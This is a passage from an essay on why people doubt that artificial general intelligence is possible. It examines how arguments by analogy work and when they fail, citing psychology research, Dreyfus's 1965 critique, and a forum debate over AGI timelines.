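People can also have good reasons for doubt that require no technical knowledge, such as experts having promised too much before. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected the Perceptron to lead to a computer that could walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its own existence. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern machine learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, but five years later hospitals were still short of radiologists.

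People who can't judge the technical arguments can sensibly judge the forecasters by their record, which justifies giving little weight to confident dates but doesn't show that AGI is impossible. Doubters have a poor record too. Dreyfus and Hofstadter were wrong about chess, and Todd's comparison suggests that most people have recently expected too little. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 51% said that AI was developing faster than they had expected, and 8% said more slowly.

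Another good reason is that many of the boldest claims come from companies with something to sell. The Next Web reports that 59% of Americans distrust companies on AI, and 76% told Quinnipiac that businesses are not open enough about how they use it. Some companies have earned this distrust. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one. In 2025 US prosecutors charged the founder of the shopping app Nate with fraud, alleging that he told investors its purchases were automated when workers in the Philippines were making them. The 6% of people who think a human writes a chatbot's answers are wrong, but given allegations like this one, their suspicion is not ridiculous.

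Some people exaggerate sincerely, and their enthusiasm can distort a forecast as much as a sales target can. Longoni suggests that programmers may also see their own products as magical, more out of passion than ignorance, but calls this only an opinion.

A company's financial interest in a claim is a reason to look for independent evidence, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. Anyone with the right software can check a proof written in Lean, so distrust of Anthropic or OpenAI is no reason to doubt the mathematics. When a company that is raising money says that AGI is two years away, outsiders have nothing comparable to check, so it is reasonable for them not to take its word for it.

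## How an argument by analogy works and when it fails

A person who cannot check a claim about AI can still compare AI with something she knows better. She might say that a calculator gets sums right without understanding arithmetic, so a chatbot can write good English without understanding it. The familiar case, the calculator, is the source of the analogy, and the disputed case, the chatbot, is its target. The argument has this form:

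1. The source has features P.
2. The source also has feature Q.
3. The target has features P.
4. So the target probably has feature Q.

Here P is producing correct results by following a procedure, and Q is not understanding them.

Good and bad analogies both have this form. *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (Davies and Russell, 1987) gives the example of John and Bob, who both own a 1982 Ford Mustang with the same engine and trim. If John's car is worth $3,500, Bob's is probably worth about the same. But the fact that John's car is red tells us almost nothing about the colour of Bob's. The cars are equally alike in both arguments, and the premises are true in both, so the first argument must be better because of something the premises leave out.

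### Matching relations

In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed an influential theory of how people make these comparisons. She argued that an analogy matches the relations between things rather than their features. "Milk is like water" compares two liquids that look and behave alike. "Heat is like water" works even though heat isn't a liquid, because heat flows from hot places to cold ones much as water flows downhill.

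An electric circuit is like a plumbing system. The battery corresponds to a pump, the wire to a pipe and the current to the flow of water. The equations also have the same form. The voltage difference along a wire is the current times the wire's resistance (Δv = iR), and the pressure difference along a pipe is the rate of flow times a constant for that pipe (Δp = fk). Someone who understands plumbing can therefore work out that doubling the voltage will double the current. But they might also wrongly expect electricity to pour out of a cut wire, as water pours out of a cut pipe.

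Psychologists broadly agree that a person reasoning by analogy thinks of a source, matches its parts to parts of the target, carries over some further claim, and checks whether that claim holds. Gentner adds that people prefer to match whole systems of connected relations, such as chains of cause and effect, and are more willing to carry over a fact that belongs to such a system than an isolated one.

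A closer match does not always make an argument by analogy stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of microbes in Antarctica's frozen lakes, which suggest that there might be life on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembled Antarctica less than it does today. But because cold makes life harder, the case for life on ancient Mars is stronger than the case for life there now.

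### What people recall and what convinces them

People often fail at the first step, even when they know a suitable source. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, asked students how a doctor could use rays to destroy a stomach tumour. Strong rays would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither the tissue nor the tumour. A good answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, but in one experiment only 8% of students thought of this without help.

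Other students had first read about a general who needed his whole army to capture a fortress. The roads to it were mined and only small groups could pass safely, so he divided the army and sent the groups down different roads to arrive at the same time. In one experiment, students memorised this story and two irrelevant ones before they saw the tumour problem. When the researchers mentioned that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 students found the answer. Without that hint, only 3 of 15 did, and two of those three said they had not thought of using the stories. Students who read only the general's story did better without a hint, but still only 41% of them found the answer.

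A misleading version of the story, in which the general digs a tunnel under the mines, also influenced students. Eight of the ten who read it suggested cutting a path to the tumour or reaching it through a tube, even though the doctor in the problem could not operate. Five of the ten who read no story made the same suggestions. The groups were small, and students had to mention every idea they considered, so some may have suggested this without believing it would work.

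A helpful story also reduced the number of other ideas people had. In a larger experiment, students who had read about the converging army offered an average of 1.17 other solutions, compared with 2.12 for students who had read nothing. This does no harm if the analogy is good, but someone who thinks of AI as a calculator, or as a brain, may stop looking for other ways to think about it.

Surface likeness strongly affects what people are reminded of. In an experiment reported in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993), 36 students read 32 short stories. In one, a hunter shoots at Karla, a hawk, and misses because his arrows have no feathers. She gives him some of hers, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. A week later the students read new stories and wrote down any old ones they were reminded of. Some new stories kept the plot but changed the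 characters. In one, a country survives a badly aimed missile attack, offers to sell its attacker computers, and receives a promise of peace. Others kept similar characters but changed the plot, so that an eagle gives a sportsman her feathers and he then kills her with an arrow that carries them. Twenty other people rated, from 1 to 5, how well one could predict the second story in each pair from the first.

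| New story | Old stories recalled | Soundness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Similar characters, same plot | 56% | 4.41 |
| Different characters, same plot | 12% | 4.16 |
| Similar characters, different plot | 53% | 2.70 |
| Different characters, different plot | 9% | 2.58 |

People were far more likely to recall a story if it had similar characters, but a shared plot made almost no difference. When they rated how sound the match between two stories was, the plot mattered far more than the characters. People therefore tend to think of sources that they would find unconvincing if they compared them carefully with the target.

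People seem to do better when they invent analogies than when they have to recall a particular story. In 2000 the psychologists Isabelle Blanchette and Kevin Dunbar asked people for analogies to a government's budget deficit. Most of the answers had little surface likeness to the problem and drew on its underlying structure.

### Judging an analogy without knowing the target

In an argument about AI, someone else often gives the listener the analogy, which helps her much as the hint did in the tumour experiment. She no longer has to think of a source, and she can probably see how it is supposed to match the target. She still has to check whether it does, which requires knowing something about the target.

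The people who rated the stories had all the information they needed in the text. Someone who hears that a chatbot is like a parrot knows what parrots do, but may know little about chatbots except that they also produce sentences. She can't tell whether the similarity goes any deeper, and may take the comparison itself as information about how chatbots work. Someone who hears that a neural network is like a brain has the same problem, even if the comparison makes her more optimistic about AGI.

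Expertise helps people check an analogy more than it helps them recall a good one. In a 1988 study by Laura Novick, described by Gentner and colleagues, expert and novice mathematicians both tended to think first of an old problem that only looked like the new one, but the experts rejected it sooner. In another study, people sometimes rated a problem with a similar story as more useful than one with the same mathematics, perhaps because they didn't know enough to recognise the shared mathematics. People outside machine learning may have similar trouble judging analogies about how AI works, though practitioners may be no better at judging analogies about whether a machine could be conscious.

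### When the conclusion follows

Davies and Russell state what is missing from the form. The conclusion follows if P determines Q, which means that any two things alike in P are also alike in Q:

for all *x* and *y*, if P(*x*) = P(*y*), then Q(*x*) = Q(*y*).

If two cars have the same make, model, engine, year and condition, we can estimate the price of one from the price of the other, because those features roughly determine what a car is worth. We can't infer its colour in the same way because those features don't determine colour.

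A person can know that P determines Q without knowing what Q is. For example, she may know that people of the same nationality usually share a native language, but not know what Hungarians speak until she meets one. She can then infer from that person, the source of the analogy, that other Hungarians probably speak Hungarian too. If she already knew that all Hungarians speak Hungarian, she wouldn't need the analogy.

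Outside mathematics, few features determine others without exception. A later paper by Davies, *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988), therefore proposes a statistical version of the condition. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* objects instead that Davies and Russell turn analogy into pure deduction. That may be a fault in a theory of how people think, but it is useful in a dispute, because the argument then depends entirely on the premise that P determines Q. A critic can refute that premise with a single pair of things that are alike in P but different in Q.

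Many analogies are meant only to show that an idea is worth taking seriously, and the philosopher Paul Bartha has proposed two tests that suit them better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he requires a clear connection between P and Q in the source, and some reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, with no known difference that would break it. In 1934, for example, the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a compound chemically similar to morphine made mice curl their tails into an S, which only morphine had been known to do. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, and later tests confirmed this. Nobody knew that these features determined pain relief, so the analogy did not prove that the compound would work, but it gave him a good reason to test it.

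### Aircraft fly without flapping

People who think AGI is possible often point out that aircraft fly without flapping their wings, and say that machines may likewise think without neurons. In this analogy, flapping corresponds to the activity of neurons, and an aircraft's engine and fixed wings correspond to a computer.

Animals fly and think by biological means. Machines can fly by other means, so, by analogy, they should be able to think by other means too. But nobody knows whether machines can do everything that animals do biologically. Machines can fly because lift depends on how air moves past a wing, regardless of whether muscles or an engine keep the wing moving. The analogy would therefore hold if thinking also depended only on conditions that a machine can supply. Engineers know this is true of flight, but nobody has a comparable theory of what thinking depends on.

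The analogy with flight is usually used to argue only that machines may be able to think, not to prove that they can. For intellectual work, it passes Bartha's tests reasonably well. The connection in the source case, flight, is clear, and machines without neurons already prove difficult theorems, so at least some intellectual work doesn't require neurons. If Penrose is right about the physics involved, brains and digital computers differ in a way that would break the analogy. The analogy is much weaker for consciousness, because nobody can check for consciousness as easily as for flight.

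### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

Dreyfus compared progress in AI to climbing a tree to reach the moon. The climber can report steady progress until he gets to the top. He argued that AI researchers can likewise report steadily better results without ever reaching human intelligence.

Steady progress toward a goal does not determine whether the goal will be reached. Health workers steadily reduced the number of smallpox cases until there were none. Someone who climbs a tree to reach the moon also makes steady progress, but fails because the tallest known tree is about 116 metres high and the moon is about 384,000 kilometres away. If we assume that AI methods also have a limit below their goal, it follows that they will fail, but the analogy is then redundant, because any method with such a limit will fail. We would still have to find out whether present AI methods have one, and nobody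 knows that they do.

The comparison works much better as an objection to enthusiasts. Some argue that AI will reach human level because it has improved steadily, which assumes that steady progress guarantees success. The climber also makes steady progress but never reaches the moon, so enthusiasts need a further reason to think their methods can reach human level. But the comparison doesn't support the claim that AGI is impossible in principle, because people did reach the moon once they had rockets.

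### A simulated storm makes nothing wet

Searle argues by analogy that a computer could simulate a mind without producing any understanding, just as it can simulate a storm without getting anyone wet. Here P is being a computer simulation of something, and Q is lacking the effects of the real thing.

Being a simulation (P) does not determine that something lacks the real thing's effects (Q). A calculator app simulates a pocket calculator and still gives the correct sum, because a sum is the same whatever computes it, whereas wetness requires water. The analogy needs a narrower P, which is being a simulation of something whose effects depend on what it is made of. It then applies to minds only if their effects depend on their material, as a storm's do.

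A simulated storm makes nothing wet, but simulated intellectual work is mostly as good as the real thing. If a simulated mathematician writes a correct proof, the proof is still correct, and a simulated translator's translation can be read like any other. Nobody knows whether understanding or consciousness is more like wetness or more like a sum, which is the same whether or not a simulation computes it. People who find the storm analogy convincing have usually assumed that it is like wetness, which is what they needed to show. Even if Searle was right about understanding, neither the storm nor his Chinese room is an argument against AGI, because neither shows that a machine can't do intellectual work.

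### Flight or perpetual motion

Flight is also used to argue that because experts wrongly called flying machines impossible, people who call AGI impossible are probably wrong too. A doubter can reply with perpetual motion. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines, and nobody has built one since. Experts were wrong about flight but right about perpetual motion, so their denial alone doesn't show whether something can be done, and the argument's conclusion depends on which precedent is chosen. Popular lists of failed predictions make flight look more typical than it is, because few people collect the denials that turned out to be right.

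Perpetual motion machines failed because any design would break the law of conservation of energy. People did eventually build flying machines, which break no physical law, and birds could already fly. AGI is more like flight in both respects, because nobody has found a law that forbids it and people already have general intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith would dispute the claim about laws, though they have not proved their case. Dualists would say that the comparison with people assumes the brain does the thinking.

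In an essay reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (Newcomb, 1906), the astronomer Simon Newcomb answered the argument from birds by writing that "the example of the bird does not prove that man can fly". A bird is a complete flying machine with its own nerves and muscles, whereas an aircraft has to carry a person who weighs more than any flying bird. Size is also a problem, because doubling every dimension of a machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area. Newcomb was right that the bird proved nothing about machines, and the human brain likewise does not prove that engineers can build an intelligent machine.

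Newcomb then offered his own precedent, squaring the circle, which mathematicians had proved impossible. He wondered whether flight might belong to the same class of problems, but he had no proof that flight was impossible.

He doubted that people could build a flying machine with the materials and forces they already knew. In a passage that Today in Science History reproduces, he called the case against any such machine about as complete as a demonstration could be. But he did not say that flight was impossible in principle, and he thought the twentieth century might reveal natural forces that would carry people between continents much faster than any bird.

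The same site dates a magazine version of the essay to October 22, 1903. Eight weeks later the Wright brothers flew a machine made of wood, cloth and wire, with a petrol engine. They needed a better design but no new force of nature. Newcomb had accepted Alexander Graham Bell's point that a different design could get around the problem of size. His mistake is a good reason to be wary of confident claims that present AI methods can't lead to AGI. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that no machine could ever be an AGI, because he didn't claim that no machine could ever fly.

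The physicist Lord Kelvin is a worse example, although people often quote him as saying "Heavier than air flying machines are impossible." Today in Science History has found no authentic source for those words. According to the quotation site *Lord Kelvin citáty*, he answered an invitation to join the Aeronautical Society in a letter of December 8, 1896, writing that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning". He was certainly too pessimistic, but he did not claim in that line that nobody could ever build a flying machine.

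## Refuting technical claims with analogies

Someone who hears that machines can't think because they have no neurons may answer, "That's like saying planes can't fly because they don't flap their wings." Skeptics use Dreyfus's remark about climbing a tree to reach the moon in the same way, against the claim that steady progress must end in AGI. In both cases the speaker likens an opponent's claim to something plainly absurd. Communication researchers Whaley and Holloway named this device the rebuttal analogy (*"Rebuttal" analogy*, 1996).

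A rebuttal analogy argues against a claim and belittles the person who made it by implying that only a fool would say it. *Perceptions of rebuttal analogy* (Whaley, 1997) gives examples from American public life, including a complaint that the only medicine for vomiting is a tablet, which is "like treating diarrhea with a suppository". Listeners must infer that the patient will lose the medicine before it can act. Whaley and Holloway, in *Rebuttal Analogy in Political Communication* (1997), describe this as an invitation to take part in a "common sense" argument. But the premise that listeners supply may be false, and leaving it unstated spares the speaker from defending it. In this example, a tablet can work if the patient takes it early enough.

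The reply about planes has the same gap. Planes disprove the general rule that machines can do things only in the way animals do them, but they are irrelevant to the claim that thinking in particular needs neurons. An audience that enjoys the comparison is unlikely to ask which of these the doubter meant.

A rebuttal analogy can also refute something that nobody said. In a television discussion that Whaley quotes, a sociologist says that the outrageous insanity pleas in the news are a small fraction of all insanity pleas. A psychiatrist answers that this is like saying nuclear leaks are not serious because they are rare, but the sociologist had said only that the cases were atypical. Similarly, someone who says that present chatbots won't lead to AGI may be told that people once called flying machines impossible, even though they didn't say AGI was impossible.

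Some analogies do little more than insult the person making a claim. When the White House budget director, who had run huge deficits, attacked Bill Clinton's deficit plan, the journalist Al Hunt said it was like the Boston Strangler criticising street crime. Hunt's comparison was about the director and left open whether he was right about the plan. Comparing AI companies' forecasts to a barber's opinion on whether you need a haircut is fairer, because it gives a reason to discount the forecasts, though not a reason to think they are wrong.

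*The pragmatic functions of rebuttal analogy* (Colston, 1999) reports three experiments suggesting that speakers can control the strength of both the argument and the attack by making the comparison more or less ironic. One of its examples compares burning fossil fuels when we could develop solar power to volunteering to urinate in your own drinking water.

### How audiences respond

Whaley thought that people choose rebuttal analogies over more respectable arguments mainly for the insult they carry, so he studied how the insult affects the speaker's reputation. His 1997 study examined politeness and whether audiences find rebuttal analogies effective and ethical. In a further experiment, *Evaluations of Rebuttal Analogy Users* (1998), participants read one of four messages containing a rebuttal analogy, or a version that made the same point without one. They judged communicators who used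 the analogy to be less ethical and less competent.

*Rebuttal analogy in persuasive messages* (Whaley and Wagner, 2000) used the same design, again with four messages. Readers found the communicator who used the analogy less likable. The analogy also affected the thoughts they reported and their recall of the arguments, but their attitudes did not differ significantly from those of people who read the plain version.

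This evidence is thin. It comes from the late 1990s, mostly from one researcher and his collaborators, and the two experiments used only four messages each. A rebuttal analogy contains both a comparison and an insult, so it's hard to tell which one readers disliked. The readers were also judging strangers, whereas people who argue about AI online often write for an audience that already agrees with them and may enjoy seeing the other side mocked. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments or run one with a claim about AI.

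The closest recent evidence comes from British politics. In *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021) asked 3,317 people in the UK to choose the more persuasive argument from pairs about issues such as fracking and a sugar tax. The 336 arguments, many adapted from speeches in Parliament, used 14 kinds of rhetoric. Personal attacks and metaphors did worst on average, while appeals to expert opinion were among the strongest. In a second experiment, the arguments judged more persuasive also changed other people's stated opinions more.

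Rebuttal analogies might do badly too, since they combine a vivid comparison with a personal attack, but Blumenau and Lauderdale did not test that combination because they allowed only one kind of rhetoric per argument. They also admit that they, or the politicians they borrowed from, may just be bad at personal attacks.

Another of the study's categories, the country comparison, is closer to a real argument by analogy. The speaker argues from what happened when another country tried a policy. Some of these comparisons, such as the one for nationalising the railways, were among the most persuasive arguments in the study, while others, such as the one for closing large shops on Boxing Day, were among the least. Their persuasiveness seems to depend heavily on the particular case.

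### Whether analogies change minds

Teachers of rhetoric have recommended analogies since Aristotle, but the experimental support is modest. For a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, *Toward a comprehensive model of analogy in persuasion*, Whaley had 140 students read six arguments about the side effects of the AIDS drug AZT. Depending on the group, none, two, four or all six arguments came with an explanatory analogy. The analogies had no significant effect on the students' attitudes and didn't help them remember the arguments.

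Researchers have studied metaphors much more often. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, a review that pooled earlier studies, found that metaphorical messages changed attitudes slightly more than literal ones, with a correlation of .07. Studies from 2001 to 2015 gave a similar figure, .09. If half of all readers were persuaded overall, a correlation of .07 would mean that a metaphorical message persuaded about 53 or 54 readers in every hundred and a literal one 46 or 47.

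In the best-known experiments of this kind, reported in *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read about rising crime in an imaginary city called Addison. Some read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and others that it was a virus infecting the city. Both groups mostly wanted tougher enforcement, but those who had read about a beast wanted it more often. This fits how people think about real beasts and viruses. When the researchers asked 28 other people what to do about a literal beast in a city, all of them suggested capturing it and then killing or caging it. For a literal virus, people suggested finding its source and preventing it from spreading.

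Another team failed to find the effect. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014) describes four experiments that added a version of the text with no metaphor, which the original studies lacked. Reading about crime made people more favourable to enforcement whether the text mentioned a beast, a virus or neither. In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky argued that people had come to understand one of the answer options differently since 2011, and that the other team's data do show the effect once you account for current attitudes to crime. They may be right, but the effect is fragile if it depends on how researchers classify the answers.

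These findings make it unlikely that an analogy often changes whether someone believes AGI is possible. But the experiments tested only a single reading, and nobody has measured the effect of hearing for years that chatbots are parrots.

### The parody of supersized machines

A parody argument is an extended rebuttal analogy. In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury argued that God must exist because the greatest being we can conceive of would be less great if it did not exist. A monk named Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove the existence of a perfect island. If the two arguments have the same form and one leads to an absurd conclusion, the form must be flawed. Anselm answered that his reasoning applied only to God. People usually defend an argument against parody this way, by saying that the parody leaves out something important.

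*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, uses an analogy to dispute arguments against AGI. The paper, an April Fools' joke, gives seven mock arguments that no machine could ever be larger than a human, though readers know that cranes and ships are. Most of the seven recognisably copy familiar arguments against AGI.

| Argument about size | Argument about intelligence |
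|---|---|
| Human growth is too complex for engineers to reproduce | The brain is too complex for engineers to reproduce |
| "Human-level largeness" has no clear meaning | "Human-level intelligence" has no clear meaning |
| Human largeness is universal, so nothing can exceed it | The human mind is universal, so nothing can exceed it |
| Belief in supersized machines has psychological origins | Belief in AGI has psychological origins |
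| A human and a machine together are always larger than the machine | A human and a machine together will always be more capable than the machine |
| A machine with the right measurements may not be truly large | A machine that behaves intelligently may not truly think |
| Quantum mechanics and Gödel's theorem rule it out | Quantum mechanics and Gödel's theorem rule it out |

The first parody refutes the simple argument from mystery, since nobody fully understands how a child grows, yet anyone can build a shed bigger than a child. It doesn't refute Landgrebe and Smith's argument, because they do more than call the brain complex. They hold that intelligence is the ability to cope with a changing world, and size involves no such ability. Their argument has weaknesses, but the comparison with size doesn't expose them.

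The parody about definitions shows that a vague term can still have clear cases. An oil tanker is larger than a human whether size means height, weight or volume. But current AI systems are far better than people at some intellectual tasks and worse at others, so whether they count as "human-level" still depends on the measure. The parody therefore works against the argument that AGI is impossible because "human-level" is unclear, but not against the narrower claim that the term is unclear.

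When the argument from universality is applied to size, its premise is false, because people are not unlimited in size. The original premise, about understanding, could still be true. Deutsch, for example, holds that people can in principle understand anything there is to understand. But he also thinks AGI is possible, and his view would at most rule out machines that understand more than people can, not machines that understand as much.

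Where a belief comes from does not settle whether it is true. The parody about psychology therefore applies equally to Dembski's charge of idolatry and to accounts that trace doubt about AGI to dualism or a wish to feel special.

A person plus a crane is larger than the crane alone, but that is no reason to deny that the crane is larger than the person. Another problem with the original argument is that adding a person doesn't always help. A strong chess program, for example, now gains little or nothing from a human partner.

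The parody barely applies to people who deny only that a machine would be conscious. A crane with the right measurements is large, but a machine with the right behaviour may or may not feel anything. The parody does apply to people who conclude that a machine couldn't do the work because it wouldn't be conscious.

The joke about Gödel's theorem is aimed at people who cite it without explaining how it applies. Lucas and Penrose did explain. The theorem concerns what formal systems can prove, so it has an obvious connection with mathematical reasoning and none with size. Refuting Lucas and Penrose requires going through the steps of their argument.

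*On the Impossibility of Super Rubik's Cube Solvers*, a later imitation written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, offers twenty reasons why AI could never beat people at solving a Rubik's Cube. Machines already solved the cube far faster than any human. Solving a puzzle is at least an intellectual task, so a doubter can't dismiss this comparison as easily as one about size. She can still object that one narrow puzzle is nothing like general intelligence.

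Neither parody is evidence that AGI is possible. A parody that applied the case against perpetual motion to bicycles would be just as silly, and perpetual motion would still be impossible.

### An exchange about AGI by 2032

An argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good, shows how people use analogies when their opponents can reply. The argument was about when AGI will arrive, and neither side claimed that it is impossible. Yarrow Bouchard, who started the argument, expected that something better than today's language models would eventually come along. But both sides used analogies in much the same way as people do when they argue about whether AGI is possible.

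In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (October 2025), Bouchard put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1% and called it less likely than the minor-party candidate Jill Stein winning the US presidency in 2028. She argued that language models mostly memorise, and that even if someone soon discovered a better approach, turning it into AGI within seven years was extremely unlikely.

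Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also doubts that language models will become AGI, objected to that last step. He asked her to imagine hearing in 2018 that an approach known from a paper or two would, within seven years, pass doctoral exams and solve new olympiad problems. He wrote that she would have called this extremely unlikely, and added, "But that's what happened!" Forum readers gave his comment a score of 71 and her post a score of 24.

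Bouchard found the analogy unpersuasive whether or not language models lead to AGI. If they do, seven years had not been enough to reach it. If they don't, their progress shows that a lot can happen in seven years, but not that AGI can be reached in that time.

Byrnes accused her of retreating from the claim that seven years was almost certainly too short to the much weaker claim that it might be. She denied this and asked him to set out his logic step by step. He replied that he had never offered a proof, only an example suggesting that seven years was a reasonable guess, perhaps a 50-50 one. He added that she had given no evidence for her confidence.

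She conceded that this was a reasonable complaint. She had treated his analogy as a formal argument when he was trying to convey an intuition, and her own view also rested on an intuition. She then offered a different precedent. She counted 41 years between the invention of backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, and AlexNet, the program that made such networks famous. Two days later she added that LeCun expected his research plan to take at least a decade and probably much longer, and called this a "much more apt point of comparison".

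Byrnes answered with Wilbur Wright, who had once guessed that powered flight was fifty years away and flew two years later.

Another commenter, titotal, used a standard rebuttal analogy against Byrnes's claim that today's software tools and computing power would speed up the next approach. Titotal said this was like arguing in 2020 that all the work spent on making Google searches fast should make language models instantaneous. Byrnes replied that tools from the era of "big data" and cloud computing had helped the people who built language models, so the comparison supported him.

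Nobody in this exchange disputed the main historical facts. They disagreed about which precedent resembled the future, and they could not settle that without knowing how much work separates a promising new idea from AGI, which was their original disagreement. Nobody knew which features of a research programme determine how long it takes. Bouchard eventually listed several precedents, from 7 years to 73, and wrote that maybe none of them was particularly apt. Three weeks after her first post, in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, she still put the chance below one in a thousand.

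Byrnes's analogy did give some reason to doubt a probability that low. Suppose there is only a 5% chance that his precedent is a good guide, and that if it is, AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2032. The overall chance is then at least 0.5%, five times Bouchard's upper limit of 0.1%. A doubtful analogy can therefore be a good reason not to be nearly certain, even though it is a poor reason to expect any particular outcome. The same reasoning applies to someone who is 99.9% sure that AGI will arrive by 2032.

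One comparison in the thread worked better. When a commenter pointed out that self-driving cars are already safer than human drivers, Bouchard replied, "A parked car is 100% safe." A parked car is safe but drives nowhere, so this counterexample proves that safety alone doesn't make a good driver. It works even if parked cars are unlike self-driving cars in other ways. The commenter accepted that the companies had made the problem easier by restricting where their cars drive, and turned to the published crash data.

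In the same thread, Bouchard wrote that language models had not come up with an interesting new idea in any field. A commenter offered to bet that within two years the models would be solving open problems in mathematics by building on the existing literature. About a year later, AI systems were proving famous conjectures. That doesn't settle whether AGI will arrive by 2032, but it gave both sides more evidence than the Wright brothers analogy could.

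### Parrots, autocomplete and geniuses

Slogans about language models are analogies with the reasoning removed. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot", because it strings words together according to how probably they follow one another, with no reference to what they mean. Written out in full, the analogy would be:

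1. A parrot produces sentences by imitating what it has heard.
2. A parrot doesn't understand the sentences.
3. A language model also produces sentences by imitation.
4. So a language model doesn't understand them either.

The argument assumes that anything that learns to speak by imitation doesn't understand language, but children also learn to speak partly by imitation. The slogan leaves out Bender and her colleagues' reasons for treating the two cases differently, which the argument depends on. The main one is that a child connects words with things and with other people's intentions, while a model is trained only on text.

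The phrase "stochastic parrot" no longer describes what language models can do, since they can prove theorems they haven't seen before and a parrot can only repeat what it has heard. It may still be true that the models don't understand what they write.

"It's just autocomplete" compares a chatbot with the phone feature that suggests the next word. The two perform a similar task, but that doesn't mean they have similar abilities. A pocket calculator and a supercomputer that forecasts the weather both do arithmetic. The word "just" is insulting because it implies that the other person has mistaken a keyboard feature for a mind.

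In December 2022 Altman answered the parrot slogan on Twitter by writing "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". The reasoning behind the analogy is that people also learn by picking up patterns, so if learning statistical patterns rules out understanding, people don't understand anything either. This will convince people who already think that brains work much like language models, but others will say that it assumes the point in dispute.

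Enthusiasts also use slogans. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described the AI he expects as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The phrase encourages listeners to assume that such systems will have everything else human geniuses have, such as good judgment about which problems matter and the ability to learn on the job for years. Amodei argues for some of this in the essay the phrase comes from, but people who repeat the phrase usually don't. The term "neural network" also suggests a likeness to the brain that holds only loosely, because the networks' units are much simpler than living neurons.

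## How AI researchers have received these denials

Few people have quarrelled with AI researchers for as long, or as bitterly, as Hubert Dreyfus, who began criticising the field in the early 1960s while teaching philosophy at MIT. People on both sides still tell his story, but in ways that don't fit what he wrote very well. Doubters say his colleagues punished him for being right, while enthusiasts say he claimed computers couldn't play chess and then lost to one.

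### What Dreyfus claimed in 1965

Dreyfus's brother Stuart was a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California. According to Brey (2001), this connection led RAND to hire Dreyfus as a consultant to evaluate its AI research, led by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Dreyfus's evaluation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), began with four predictions that Simon had made in 1957. Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, a computer would prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of programs.

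Eight years later, none of this was close to happening. A ten-year-old beginner had beaten Newell and Simon's chess program in 35 moves. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, which Dreyfus called the field's "most unequivocal failure".

He thought these disappointments all occurred because people rely on three abilities that nobody can break down into the separate, definite steps a digital computer needs. He called the first fringe consciousness. A chess player is dimly aware of the whole board while she looks at part of it, and this draws her to a promising area before she counts out any moves. The second is telling what is essential in a problem from what is incidental. The third is ambiguity tolerance, which means using an idea precisely enough for the situation without settling everything it could mean.

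Dreyfus's most careful argument is about ambiguity. A chess program needs a definition of "danger". Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead, and whether capturing it would allow a checkmate. But working these out requires knowing which other pieces are in danger. Dreyfus concluded that a full definition would put the program in a loop, while a simple one would make it play crudely.

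The circular dependence is less of a problem than he thought. If *x* = 10 − *y* and *y* = *x*/4, each unknown depends on the other, but the equations still have a solution (*x* = 8, *y* = 2). A program can likewise start with a rough guess about every piece and improve all the guesses together.

Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activities into four areas, according to how far they depend on the three human abilities.

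| Area | His examples | What he expected of digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Memory games, word-by-word translation | Success |
| Non-formal | Riddles, translating natural language, recognising distorted patterns | Complete failure |
| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, checkers, some logic | Success |
| Complex formal | Chess, Go, harder mathematics | Success only to a small extent |

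He argued that digital computers were limited, not that no machine could ever think. He wrote that progress in the harder areas would need "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only existing example. Even his comparison with alchemy allows for eventual success, since he noted that people did finally turn lead into gold by working on the atomic nucleus instead of with chemicals. He recommended that people and computers work together until someone found the equivalent for AI, and suggested that a chess player with a machine to count out moves would be formidable. Such partnerships later beat the best chess programs for some years.

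### Papert's reply and the chess game

Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, replied to Dreyfus in a long memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968). Papert called Dreyfus's conclusions banal, since taxi drivers and his own "maiden Aunt Agatha" believed them just as firmly. He respected Aunt Agatha more because she gave her real reasons, which were that machines do not love and do not make jokes. He was bothered that so many people praised Dreyfus's papers because they liked the conclusions, without caring whether the arguments were good.

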